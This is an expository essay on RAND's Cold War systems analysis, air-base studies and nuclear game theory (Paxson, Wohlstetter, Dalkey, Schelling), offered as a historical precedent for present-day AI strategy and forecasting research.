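# Cold War Systems Analysis and Nuclear Strategy as Precedents for AI Strategy

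## The strategists and the decisions they faced

Systems analysis is a way of choosing between future weapons, forces or policies by modelling what each would cost and achieve. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, developed it for the United States Air Force in the late 1940s. Over the next two decades, they and former colleagues in the Pentagon used it, game theory (the mathematics of conflict between rational players) and numerical measures of progress to advise the American government on nuclear war and then on Vietnam. A newer community, some of whose members work at RAND, now gives advice about artificial intelligence (AI) more powerful than any that exists. Like the nuclear strategists, its members have to recommend action on events that have never happened.

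### RAND and the "science of warfare"

RAND began as General Henry "Hap" Arnold's attempt to keep civilian scientists working for the military after the Second World War. During the war, physicists, mathematicians and economists had worked out how the Allied forces could best use radar, bombers and depth charges. Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, expected them to return to universities and industry once the fighting stopped. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he had thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget. In the autumn of 1945, over lunch at an air base near San Francisco, he pledged ten million of it to a new research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. The company's president, Donald Douglas, was a hunting friend whose daughter had married Arnold's son.

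Project RAND (short for "research and development") was operating by March 1946 as a separate division of Douglas, under a contract to provide the airmen with "independent objective analyses". David Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997) describes how quickly both sides tired of the arrangement. Douglas's managers feared that housing the Air Force's advisers looked like a conflict of interest and would cost them aircraft orders, while the researchers disliked working in a firm organised around products. RAND became a non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948, and the Air Force contract followed on 1 November, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The Ford Foundation gave the new corporation an interest-free loan of $1 million and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's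 *RAND Corporation*. The Air Force continued to pay for most of the work until 1962.

RAND depended on one client, the Air Force, but was willing to defy it. *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), RAND's celebratory anniversary volume, says its founders had agreed that it should choose its own subjects as far as possible. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to rein RAND in during the early 1960s, its president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it. The Air Force gave way, and its negotiator complained of having "a gun at our head". So the analysts were not simply telling the Air Force what it wanted to hear, but much of their work was secret, and outsiders may not have been able to check it.

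RAND's *Our History* describes the organization's early mathematicians and engineers as determined to develop "a science of war". John Williams, who ran the mathematics department, reasoned in 1947 that since scientific method had succeeded with small, isolated parts of warfare during World War II, it might succeed with the whole. He and his colleagues looked for a measure of "military worth", a number planners could use to compare one gadget, tactic or strategy with another.

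They disagreed early about how much such a measure could cover. At a meeting in December 1946, the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to analyze mainly what could be counted, meaning weapons, their physical effects and the enemy's countermeasures. He argued that results would become less reliable the further an analysis moved from hard data. Olaf Helmer, a logician on RAND's staff, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty that included human behaviour. The group chose an approach closer to Helmer's, and RAND soon had departments of economics and social science alongside its engineers. Hounshell credits that decision with some of RAND's most outstanding research. It also led the analysts to study questions with little hard data, where Wilks had warned that results would be less reliable.

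### Decisions without evidence

Wartime operations research inspired them. It uses data to improve an existing operation with a known goal. In 1941, for example, the physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found from combat records that British aircrews were setting depth charges to explode at 100 feet, although pilots could still locate only those submarines that had dived about 25 feet. The air command changed the setting and damaged far more submarines. Anyone who doubted Blackett's reasoning could compare the results before and after the change.

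Systems analysis compares future forces or policies by their modelled cost and effectiveness, when goals, technology and the enemy are all uncertain. One example is whether American bombers of the 1960s should use overseas bases, refuel in the air, or be built larger to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Charles Hitch (1955), who headed RAND's economics division, explained how much harder this was than wartime operations research. His typical example of the wartime work was choosing a bomber formation for raids on Germany. The aircraft, bombs, targets and defences were all given, which left at most sixteen cases to compare. An analyst looking ten years ahead could take none of these as given. Ten unknowns with four possible values each make more than a million cases, so someone has to decide which ones to study.

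Combat records could not settle that. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none, and nobody had fought a war in which both sides held nuclear weapons. The adversary was also secretive. The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter became known outside the Pentagon for *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which pointed out that a totalitarian state could hide the size and position of its forces much better than a democracy could. Even the cost of the planners' own weapons was hard to predict. The estimate for one American missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

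Planners could not avoid the choice by waiting for better information, because aircraft and missiles take years to develop and a government that postponed the decision would still have some force or other when the time came. They also could not rely on their best guess about everything. Hitch supposed that there were ten uncertain factors and a 60 per cent chance of guessing each correctly, which made the chance of getting all ten right about six in a thousand. He still argued for using models, because the problems ran across so many fields that nobody was expert in all of them and nobody's unaided intuition deserved trust. A model at least let specialists combine their knowledge. He conceded that the value of analysis for problems this broad was "comparatively unproved".

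### The vocabulary of nuclear war

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, such as a surprise Soviet missile attack on American bomber bases. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive, such as a raid by the bombers that escaped. The difference is central to Wohlstetter's essay. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never leave the ground. Even if they were dispersed to ten sites and heavily sheltered, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

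If the attacker divides his warheads evenly, each bomber faces a thousand of them, and its chance of surviving is one in a million if every missile independently has a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target. If that 1.4 per cent is halved, the bomber's chance rises to about one in a thousand. Wohlstetter's conclusion still holds, because ten bombers would still be no deterrent. But his figure depends heavily on the chance assumed for each missile, and in the same essay he warned against confidence about the yield and accuracy of Soviet missiles.

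Two further terms describe what the weapons would be used to attack. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons and the means of commanding them, as in a strike on missile silos and submarine bases. Countervalue means attacking cities and industry. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nuclear states' targeting policies, warns against reducing countervalue to "city-busting", since such plans may also cover economic and political infrastructure. It adds that the two categories overlap. Headquarters and other military targets are often in or near cities, and either kind of attack would kill millions of civilians. The distinction matters more to the size of an arsenal. A country that wants to destroy its enemy's weapons before they are launched needs many accurate weapons, which the enemy may reasonably take for preparations to strike first.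 A country that threatens only retaliation against cities and industry needs fewer.

### From the Soviet bomb to Vietnam

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than the American military had expected. The test caused alarm in the United States as RAND was finishing its first large systems analysis, a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. The next year, the Korean War began and President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon. This weapon draws its energy from fusion and can be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

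In 1951 Ernst Plesset, who ran RAND's physics division, learned from weapons scientists he knew that a hydrogen bomb now looked feasible. He recruited James Lipp, the economist Charles Hitch and the political scientist Bernard Brodie to study in secret what it would do. In the winter of 1951–52 they drew circles for blast and heat and laid them over maps. They calculated that 55 bombs, each equal to 20 million tons of TNT, would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp, who was doing the same exercise for a battlefield in Western Europe, gave up after three weeks. Brodie concluded that exchanging these weapons would be "national suicide". He, Hitch and Plesset nonetheless agreed that the United States had to build the bomb before the Russians did, and in American Heritage's account their secret briefings helped win political support for it. The first test followed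 on 1 November 1952.

Hydrogen bombs also improved the prospects of long-range missiles. Missiles had been too inaccurate to make good weapons, but early in 1954 Bruno Augenstein of RAND argued that a warhead in the megaton range would make up for a wide miss. In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and Americans became alarmed about Soviet rocketry. Wohlstetter thought Washington had drawn the wrong lesson by trying to match Soviet bombers, rockets and engineers, because deterrence depended on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate.

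RAND analysts moved from advising the government to holding office in 1961. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and chose another RAND analyst, Alain Enthoven, to lead its work in systems analysis. The two men brought RAND's way of weighing cost against effectiveness into the defence budget. McNamara's Pentagon then had to run a war in Vietnam that was quite unlike the one RAND had spent fifteen years preparing for. RAND published more than 500 reports related to the war, though INFORMS finds that relatively few involved operations research. Vietnam is therefore better evidence about a wider official habit of relying on numbers to make decisions than about RAND's mathematical techniques.

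### AI strategy

AI strategy is the attempt to work out what governments, companies and others should do about AI systems far more capable than today's, before anyone has built them. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Its broadest branch is macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices most affect humanity's long-run future. The *Macrostrategy Research Group* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, studied existential risks, events that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI.

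Part of these researchers' work is forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. Forethought, an AI macrostrategy research group, said in its launch announcement that AI systems would most likely be doing most AI research within two to eight years. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* and, in December 2025, an updated forecasting model. Researchers also estimate the probability of catastrophes, such as AI causing human extinction within a given number of years.

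RAND has returned to something like its old role as an adviser. According to its paper *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, it started an initiative in December 2023 to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerges, and its researchers again use games as well as studies. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, lay out six archetypal national strategies and several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking however events turn out. Laboratories have also taken up ideas from the field. Philosophers and other researchers looking for neglected problems first pressed the question of whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now has it on its agenda.

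80,000 Hours acknowledges that researchers doing such work often cannot check their conclusions against reality, because many of the systems and political conditions they theorise about do not exist yet. They are better placed than the nuclear strategists in one respect, since some of the dangers have started to appear, including sophisticated cyberattacks carried out with AI. The guide also gives an example of governments acting on a vivid but mistaken forecast. After the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent worldwide famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of access to water, ration cards and medical care.

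AI strategists will not necessarily repeat the nuclear strategists' mistakes just because the two situations are alike. In 1955 Hitch defended systems analysis by arguing that its difficulties belonged to the military problems themselves, and that intuition and debate ran into the same ones. Where he was right, a different method would not have prevented the failures. But some failures may have come from the methods, such as choosing the wrong quantity to maximise, assuming that an opponent reasons as the analyst does, or letting people who shared the analysts' premises judge the results. Those failures should recur wherever people work in the same way. The question is which Cold War failures came from the methods, and whether AI strategists now use those methods.

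## How a systems analysis worked, from bombers to air bases

RAND's analysts followed roughly the same steps whatever they were studying. They settled on an objective, listed alternative ways of reaching it, estimated what each would cost and modelled what each would achieve. They also chose a criterion, the quantity that the best alternative would maximise or minimise, such as damage per dollar, and used it to calculate a ranking. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook based on RAND's courses for officers and defence civilians, divides the work into formulation, search, evaluation and interpretation. RAND's first large analysis went wrong at formulation, where the analyst decides what to count.

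### Two forces that swap places

An invented example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose an air force has $800 million to spend and wants to destroy as many enemy factories as possible. It can buy propeller bombers at $2 million each or jets at $8 million each. One in five propeller bombers will get past the defences, compared with three in five jets. Each bomber carries one bomb, and every bomber that gets through destroys one factory and returns home. The money buys 400 propeller bombers, which destroy 80 factories, or 100 jets, which destroy 60. The propeller force is better if the criterion is damage per dollar in a single strike.

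If only 100 bombs exist, 300 of the propeller bombers have nothing to carry. The other 100 destroy 20 factories, while the jets still destroy 60. If bombs are plentiful but the war lasts for three strikes, only 80 propeller bombers return from the first strike and 16 from the second, while 60 jets return from the first and 36 from the second. After the third strike, the jets have destroyed about 118 factories and the propeller bombers about 99.

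The aircraft, prices and chances of getting through are the same in all three cases, and the arithmetic is right each time. The ranking depends on what the analyst counts and what he treats as scarce. The propeller force also loses 320 crews in the first strike, compared with 40 for the jets, but none of these criteria includes crew losses.

### The Paxson study

RAND's study of how to bomb the Soviet Union had both weaknesses. Edwin Paxson, an applied mathematician who had worked on military problems during the war, led it. His team calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. According to Hounshell, they looked for the most damage at the least cost in a single-strike campaign. The best result came from a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers of the World War II type, carrying atomic bombs. The team did not account for how little fissile material (the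 uranium or plutonium in an atomic bomb) the United States had.

Air Force officers, most of them pilots, hated the result because they had hoped RAND would recommend a bomber far more advanced than anything flying. Their disappointment is a weak objection by itself, since a service that likes advanced aircraft may need to hear that cheap ones would do. The shortage of bombs and the assumption of a single strike are much stronger objections. Comparing 400,000 configurations did not protect the analysis from either problem, because Paxson's team scored them all by the same criterion, and adding more candidates could not show that the criterion was wrong.

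RAND's staff came to call this the "specification problem". They had to specify exactly what they were optimising, then ask whether it was the right thing to optimise and whether anyone could find an optimum in something as large, changeable and uncertain as a global nuclear war. More computing power would help with the last question at most. The analyst has to decide whether to economise on dollars, bombs or aircrews before the computing starts, by judging what matters and what is scarce.

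A major review of systems analysis followed, and RAND tried again with the Air Defense Study, which it completed in 1951. This too failed to produce a workable way of optimising air warfare as a whole. An internal document quoted by Hounshell proposed that RAND pick out "key component problems in which large payoffs may exist" and attempt no more broad systems analyses in the field. RAND gave up its search for a general theory of air warfare, and its analysts turned to smaller questions, although its mathematicians kept developing tools, including game theory, that might one day have served such a theory.

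### Where to put the bombers

One of these was where to base the American bomber force. The work began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Force's headquarters staff, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which reported a later phase. The main results are in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known as R-266.

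The report started from the plans for 1956 of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers. Most of the force would be medium bombers, about 1,600 B-47s. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the industrial heartland of the Soviet Union was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the bases in the United States. SAC therefore meant to keep most of its B-47s at home in peacetime, fly nearly all of them overseas when war broke out, and fight from there. Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four ways of operating the force:

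- from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, as SAC planned, but with stronger defences;
- from overseas bases farther back;
- from the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in the air;
- from the United States, with the bombers landing overseas only to refuel.

They compared systems mainly by how much each would cost to destroy most of a fixed list of Soviet industrial targets in the first two months of a war, while Soviet bombers attacked the American bases. They also reversed the test and counted how many targets each system could destroy on a fixed budget.

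Basing bombers far from their targets was expensive. Using tankers to extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the bomber system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. Refuelling at a base on the ground was far cheaper. The base added about 15 per cent to the cost of buying a wing of B-47s and operating it for three years, not counting the base's defence or any damage to it.

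But bases close to the targets were also close to Soviet bombers. About five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where warning times were too short for crews to get their aircraft away. The team estimated that a surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States if radar gave SAC too little warning, and less than 20 per cent if it gave enough. Moving the overseas bases partway back hardly helped, because they would still be outside the deep American radar network and a single atomic bomb could wreck most of the aircraft parked on a base.

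Refuelling on the ground avoided most of this danger because the bombers would land near enemy territory for only two or three hours, at irregular times and at a few of many possible bases. An attacker would probably hit an empty base. The table gives Wohlstetter and colleagues' estimates of the three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of a B-47 force able to destroy the industrial targets. The number of atomic bombs the Soviets use against SAC ranges from 30 in the first row to 240 in the last.

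| Soviet attack on the bases | Refuelling on the ground | Fighting from advanced overseas bases | Refuelling in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.4 | 32.5 | 40.1 |
| Moderate | 26.4 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| High | 34.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |

Refuelling on the ground is by far the cheapest system in every row. The cost ranking of the other two reverses as the Soviet attack grows. The overseas force needs 580 spare B-47s to replace those destroyed on the ground in a low level of attack, and 1,500 in a moderate one.

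With a fixed budget of $40 billion and a moderate Soviet attack, refuelling on the ground led by even more. That force destroyed 501 targets, the overseas force 165 and the air-refuelled force 88. The overseas force came second here, although at the same level of attack it had been the most expensive way of doing the fixed job, by a small margin. The change of criterion may not be the only reason. The team gave the overseas force 974 more bombers in the fixed-budget comparison than in the fixed-job one, for less money, so other assumptions must have differed too. Anyone choosing between the overseas and air-refuelled systems would have had to find out which assumptions had changed, but the recommendation was unaffected because refuelling on the ground led in both comparisons.

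### Why the smaller question went better

Paxson's team had tried to choose the bombers and the bombs together. Wohlstetter's team took the bombers as given, since the types that SAC would fly for the rest of the decade were more or less settled. It also took its list of industrial targets from other RAND studies, and said that it had not tackled the difficult problem of how much destroying those targets would matter in a war. The team thus set aside a large part of the specification problem rather than solving it. The remaining questions were mostly about distances, warning times, fuel and blast damage, and engineers could check much of that piece by piece.

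Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers Soviet air defences would shoot down, so an estimate that one system was 10 per cent better than another would have meant little. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore looked for a system with a clear advantage against any likely enemy, and did not try to measure how large the advantage was. Because all the systems used the same aircraft, an error about Soviet air defences would affect all of them, though not equally.

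They then tested each force against a Soviet enemy stronger than SAC had planned for. The force that refuelled on the ground still destroyed more than 260 targets, while the overseas force destroyed 67 and the air-refuelled force 13. The team also supposed that every ally, including Canada, had withdrawn its bases. The bombers would then have to fly one-way missions from the United States, supported by tankers and converted B-47s, but could still destroy 206 targets. The system designed to do without overseas bases could destroy only 88 on the same budget.

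The recommendation was also easy to carry out. Most of the overseas sites were already in the Air Force's plans, and SAC's heavy bombers already used bases abroad in much the way the report proposed. Hounshell says this study influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems analysis in the years before 1962. He also complains that historians have paid it so much attention that they mistake it for RAND's work as a whole.

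The analysis succeeded in the sense that its ranking survived many changes of assumption and officials took it seriously, but it was never tested in war. The team also acknowledged that its criterion was open to question, because the bomber force was mainly meant to deter a war, and the best force for deterring a war is not necessarily the best for winning it. Overseas bases looked better for attacks coordinated with armies in Europe, and for a war like Korea, fought without atomic weapons. The team answered that SAC could turn refuelling bases into operating bases if it had to.

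### Protecting the force from missiles

RAND's 1956 report R-290 extended the work to hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. Like Wohlstetter's later essay on deterrence, it judged an air force by what would survive an attack. In one hypothetical 1956 attack, 148 Soviet bombers flew through gaps in the radar network and destroyed 95 per cent of the American aircraft at the bases they hit.

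RAND compared ways of spending an extra $3.4 billion over six years. The money could buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers. If none of the force was on alert, what survived an attack in the early 1960s by 250 missiles and 300 bombers could destroy at most 8 per cent of a list of Soviet urban targets. Keeping a third of the planned force on alert would help, but RAND thought the result still too weak to deter. The same money could instead pay for some fifty protective measures, such as extending the radar network to the south, moving units inland from the coasts, sheltering aircraft and preparing spare airfields. The surviving force could then destroy 85 per cent of the targets.

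The target list had changed from industry to cities, because most Soviet bombers and missiles would already have left their bases by the time the United States retaliated. RAND confined itself to how to spend whatever budget the government chose, and recommended spending about 5 per cent of the money for SAC and its defence on protection. It did not claim to know how much surviving power would be enough to deter, and it declined to say how many bombers the country needed.

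RAND ran two cases to see whether that answer depended on guesses about the enemy. In the harder one, the Soviet Union attacked with 500 intercontinental missiles and 500 bombers, and the surviving American force had to destroy 85 per cent of 270 urban targets. In the easier one, the attack was a little over half as large, Soviet air defences were half as effective, and destroying 40 per cent of the targets was enough. The recommended programme was by far the cheapest way to meet either requirement.

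This is a sensitivity analysis, a test of how much a model's answer changes with its inputs, but it covered a narrower range than it appears to. Even the easier case gave the Soviet Union 250 intercontinental missiles, a weapon that intelligence officers did not expect it to have until 1960 or 1961. RAND called its estimates moderate, and some parts of the programme made sense against bombers alone. But just over half of the $3.4 billion was for aircraft shelters, which RAND wanted chiefly as protection against missiles. The case for the shelters therefore depended on the missile forecast, and RAND did not test it against a much smaller missile force in these comparisons.

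### RAND's own warnings

Some of the sharpest early criticism of systems analysis came from inside RAND. In the year R-266 appeared, an internal working paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (Alchian and Kessel, 1954), warned that such analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed. Herman Kahn, later famous for his books on nuclear war, and his colleague Irwin Mann drew up a list of "Ten Common Pitfalls". RAND's two-page *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) treats the formulation of the problem as crucial and advises analysts to care about the question rather than the model. It also recommends going through the process several times and inventing new alternatives along the way, because no inquiry or optimisation can be complete.

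In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Edward Quade (1966), who taught the method for RAND, separated the difficulties that come with a problem from those that the analyst brings to it. The first group included choosing a measure of effectiveness, handling uncertainty and dealing with whatever can't be quantified. The second included the analyst's own bias. The 1968 textbook has a longer list, which includes clinging to cherished beliefs, using side issues as criteria and letting a model replace the decision-maker. Its section on the limits of analysis concedes that systems analysis "falls short of scientific research", although RAND's mathematicians had hoped twenty years earlier to found a science of war.

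These warnings would have helped Paxson, whose troubles began with the formulation of the problem. They are less useful to analysts who don't realize they have formulated a problem badly. An analyst told to choose the right criterion may still not know which one is right, and people who cling to a cherished belief seldom think of it that way.

Quade and Boucher nonetheless held that systems analysis, despite its weaknesses, gave more reliable results than any alternative. The best argument for this is that a modeller has to write down assumptions, which critics can then attack, while a general who relies on experience need not state his. Paxson's study supports the argument up to a point, since anyone who knew how few bombs there were could look at what it counted and see what was missing. R-290 is a better example. It examined the war games that had reassured senior officials about American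 retaliation, and found that the designers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance. Too often, they had also sent the imaginary Soviet bombers straight at the strongest defences so that the defenders could practise. Once these assumptions were pointed out, the games were no longer reassuring.

Critics can do this only if they can see the model and have some reason to doubt it. R-290 was classified, and its title page forbade quoting or summarising it without permission. People outside RAND did review the air-base study, through a committee the Air Force set up in 1953. Most of the other Air Force studies of SAC's vulnerability that R-290 cites in support were top secret.

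## Game theory at RAND and why enthusiasm faded

RAND's air-base studies specified the Soviet attack in advance. Wohlstetter's team tried attacks of several sizes, but a real enemy would plan its attack around the force the Americans had chosen. Game theory lets both sides choose. Its founders, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and RAND's mathematicians were applying it to military problems by the end of the 1940s. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, mentions a Pentagon analyst who in 1949 hoped the theory would work "just as we hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would work".

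### Solving a game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. A payoff matrix is a table of those payoffs. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so each cell needs only one number.

O'Neill gives an example from the British campaign in Malaya. Insurgents could either storm a British convoy or snipe at it, and the British could choose between formations. Suppose the convoy can travel close together or spread out, and that these (invented) numbers are the average British casualties:

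| | Insurgents storm | Insurgents snipe |
|---|---|---|
| Close formation | 2 | 6 |
| Spread-out formation | 8 | 4 |

If the convoy always keeps close, the insurgents will snipe and it will lose 6 men a day. If it always spreads out, they will storm it and it will lose 8. But if the British officer tosses a coin each morning to choose the formation, the average loss is 5 whether the insurgents storm (half of 2 plus half of 8) or snipe (half of 6 plus half of 4). The coin toss is the minimax strategy, the one that makes the worst average loss as small as possible. The insurgents' equivalent is to storm one day in four, at random, which causes an average of 5 casualties whichever formation they meet, so neither side can guarantee itself a better average than 5.

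The real officers did something very similar. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade's choice of hand decided the formation.

In *Games and Simulations*, a talk given after the early excitement had passed, RAND researcher Norman Dalkey (1964) recalled why planners had liked such answers. A minimax strategy was both optimal and safe, because an enemy who played badly could only help them. They could even announce the strategy beforehand. The British would lose nothing by telling the insurgents about the coin, as long as they hid how it had landed. They also didn't have to guess how likely the insurgents were to storm, which made the method attractive to people facing an opponent as secretive as the Soviet Union.

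The convoys suited the theory unusually well, though. The two sides met daily, so officers could count casualties and correct the table. Each side chose without knowing the other's choice, and in a single skirmish it is reasonable to count one side's losses as the other's gains.

### From duels to a trickle

Some of RAND's early problems were nearly as tidy. In the late 1940s Lloyd Shapley, Richard Bellman, David Blackwell and others studied duels, in which two opponents approach each other and each must decide when to fire. Firing early lowers the chance of hitting, but waiting may let the opponent fire first. The duels modeled a fighter deciding when to open fire on an atomic bomber. The mathematicians made the game zero-sum by counting only the chance of destroying the bomber and ignoring whether the fighter survived, which they could justify because one bomb would do so much damage. In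 the late 1950s RAND researchers studied when to launch missiles that crews first had to raise out of their shelters, which exposed the missiles to attack. By 1962 the United States was deploying missiles that fired straight from their silos, so the answer mattered less.

By 1964, according to Dalkey, military applications had shrunk to "a trickle" because interesting games were extremely hard to compute, and those with attack and defence on both sides looked hopeless even for the most powerful computers. Even a game with simple rules can have a very complicated solution. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players divide their forces among three positions, and whoever has more at two of them wins. Some of the best strategies found in 1950 involve Cantor sets, which are infinitely intricate patterns of points that a staff officer could not use as a plan.

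His other reason was that nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously. Theorists had ways of handling such games, and *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), a chapter for a proposed RAND book on military planning, covered them. But the solutions usually required some cooperation between the players, which seemed out of place in a war.

Faster computers eventually eased the first difficulty. In 1989 Jerome Bracken solved a model of nuclear war with twelve stages and 20 million possible paths in about three minutes on a Cray supercomputer. But a computer can't determine how much each government values the possible outcomes of a nuclear war.

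Game theory did better on the narrower question of how the costs of attack and defence compare, which did not require predicting whether anyone would start a war. In 1964 the Air Force general Glenn Kent completed a secret study of ways to make nuclear war less destructive, including a vast anti-missile system. His group used a game in which the defender divides interceptors among targets and the attacker, who knows the allocation, divides warheads among the same targets. The game also made the questionable assumption that the attacker knew when the defender would fire. The group found that the defence would be expensive and that an enemy could overcome it more cheaply by adding missiles. O'Neill considers this the most solid use of game theory in policy, and credits the study with strengthening the case for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

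### Dalkey's nuclear game

Dalkey thought it too early to give up on harder questions, and tried to show that game theory could be useful for analyzing nuclear war itself. He started from a payoff table that other analysts were already using. In it, two countries, Blue and Red, each aim most of their weapons either at the other's weapons (counterforce) or at the other's cities and industry (countervalue). Neither can destroy enough enemy weapons to save itself.

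| | Red chooses counterforce | Red chooses countervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue chooses counterforce | Roughly even | Blue destroyed, Red wins |
| Blue chooses countervalue | Blue wins, Red destroyed | Both destroyed |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue is destroyed anyway and loses nothing by attacking cities too. Countervalue (attacking cities) therefore dominates counterforce (attacking weapons), since it is never worse and sometimes better. The same is true for Red, so both are destroyed. Analysts had used this table to argue that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely, and that it would ruin both sides if it came.

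Dalkey supposed that each further loss would matter more to a government as damage approached a critical level, and he objected that the table ignored this. Analysts had defined that level in several ways, for instance as the point beyond which a country could not recover in a reasonable time. Dalkey's companion report, *Solvable Nuclear War Models* (1964), contains the calculation.

Each side has 150 missiles, and the critical level is 100 lost targets. A missile aimed at a city target always destroys it, while one aimed at an enemy missile has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The two sides attack simultaneously, and each decides what share of its missiles to use for counterforce. Blue's payoff is

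damage to Red − damage to Blue − 1,000 / (100 − damage to Blue) + 10

and Red's has the same form. The fraction represents growing concern. When Blue has lost 50 targets, losing one more is about as bad for Blue as destroying 1.4 Red targets is good. After 87 losses the figure is about 7, and after 95 it is 41.

Without the fraction, a missile aimed at a city gains one target, while a missile aimed at Red's force saves at most about a fifth of one. So both sides fire everything at cities, and each loses 150 targets, well past the critical level. With the fraction, Dalkey found an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each side uses 37.5 per cent of its missiles for counterforce and loses about 87 targets, which is below the critical level. If both fired only at missiles, neither would lose any targets.

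Nobody had measured the term that reversed the conclusion. Dalkey chose its value of 1,000 himself, and it controls how far from disaster the two sides stop. If it is 10 instead, his equations still give an equilibrium, but each side loses about 99 targets. Mutual destruction also remains an equilibrium. If Red fires everything at cities, Blue will lose at least 120 targets whatever it does, so it again has nothing to lose by attacking cities. Dalkey's equilibrium is the only one that a side makes itself worse off by leaving, but the players could still end up in mutual destruction. And because both sides attack at the same moment, the game cannot show whether better counterforce weapons would tempt one of them to strike first.

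Dalkey acknowledged that the literature on military policy could not establish that concern increases in this way, especially for Soviet leaders, and in some places suggested the opposite. A country close to ruin might feel that one or two more losses made little difference. Dalkey rejected this alternative because it would make both sides prefer outcomes in which both suffered more, which he thought unreasonable in war. His argument was about what governments ought to want, and he had no measurements of what they did want. Such values were hard to get. For an influential 1959 report on counterforce, three RAND researchers had asked strategists there to estimate how much Soviet leaders would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. They left out some payoffs, including the one for an American surrender.

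Dalkey treated his results as hypotheses and proposed to test them with more detailed models. A fast game called STROP would find promising strategies, and two other programs would turn them into war plans with flight times, refuelling and losses over enemy territory. These programs could show that a plan was impractical, but not whether Soviet leaders felt the increasing concern on which the equilibrium depended.

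### Schelling and the theory of threats

The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling had already taken a different approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treated most conflicts as bargaining. He considered pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. Enemies with hydrogen bombs share at least an interest in avoiding mutual destruction. So he was less interested in how to use force efficiently than in how to get results from force without using it.

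A threat works only if the other side believes it, and they may doubt it if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. One answer is commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridges behind it can convince an enemy that it won't retreat. Losing an ability can also protect people. Voters in a secret ballot cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can gain by threatening them. Schelling concluded from such cases that having fewer options, worse communications or less self-control is sometimes an advantage.

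Burning bridges does little to convince an adversary that a government would deliberately start a war that destroyed both countries over a limited dispute. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government keeps taking steps, such as entering a limited war, that raise the risk of a catastrophe neither side wants, until one side gives way. O'Neill compares the two sides to people roped together on a slippery slope that ends in a precipice. He doubts that governments could carry out such schemes, but says they became the standard way of thinking about nuclear deterrence.

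Schelling used some small payoff matrices, but most of these ideas do not depend on solving a game. He wrote in 1960 that game theory had been very useful for clarifying concepts, but that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". In a 1980 preface he recalled hoping that theorists would turn to practical applications. He now thought he had been wrong, because most had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". A journal editor had recently made him remove some two-by-two matrices in case they intimidated readers.

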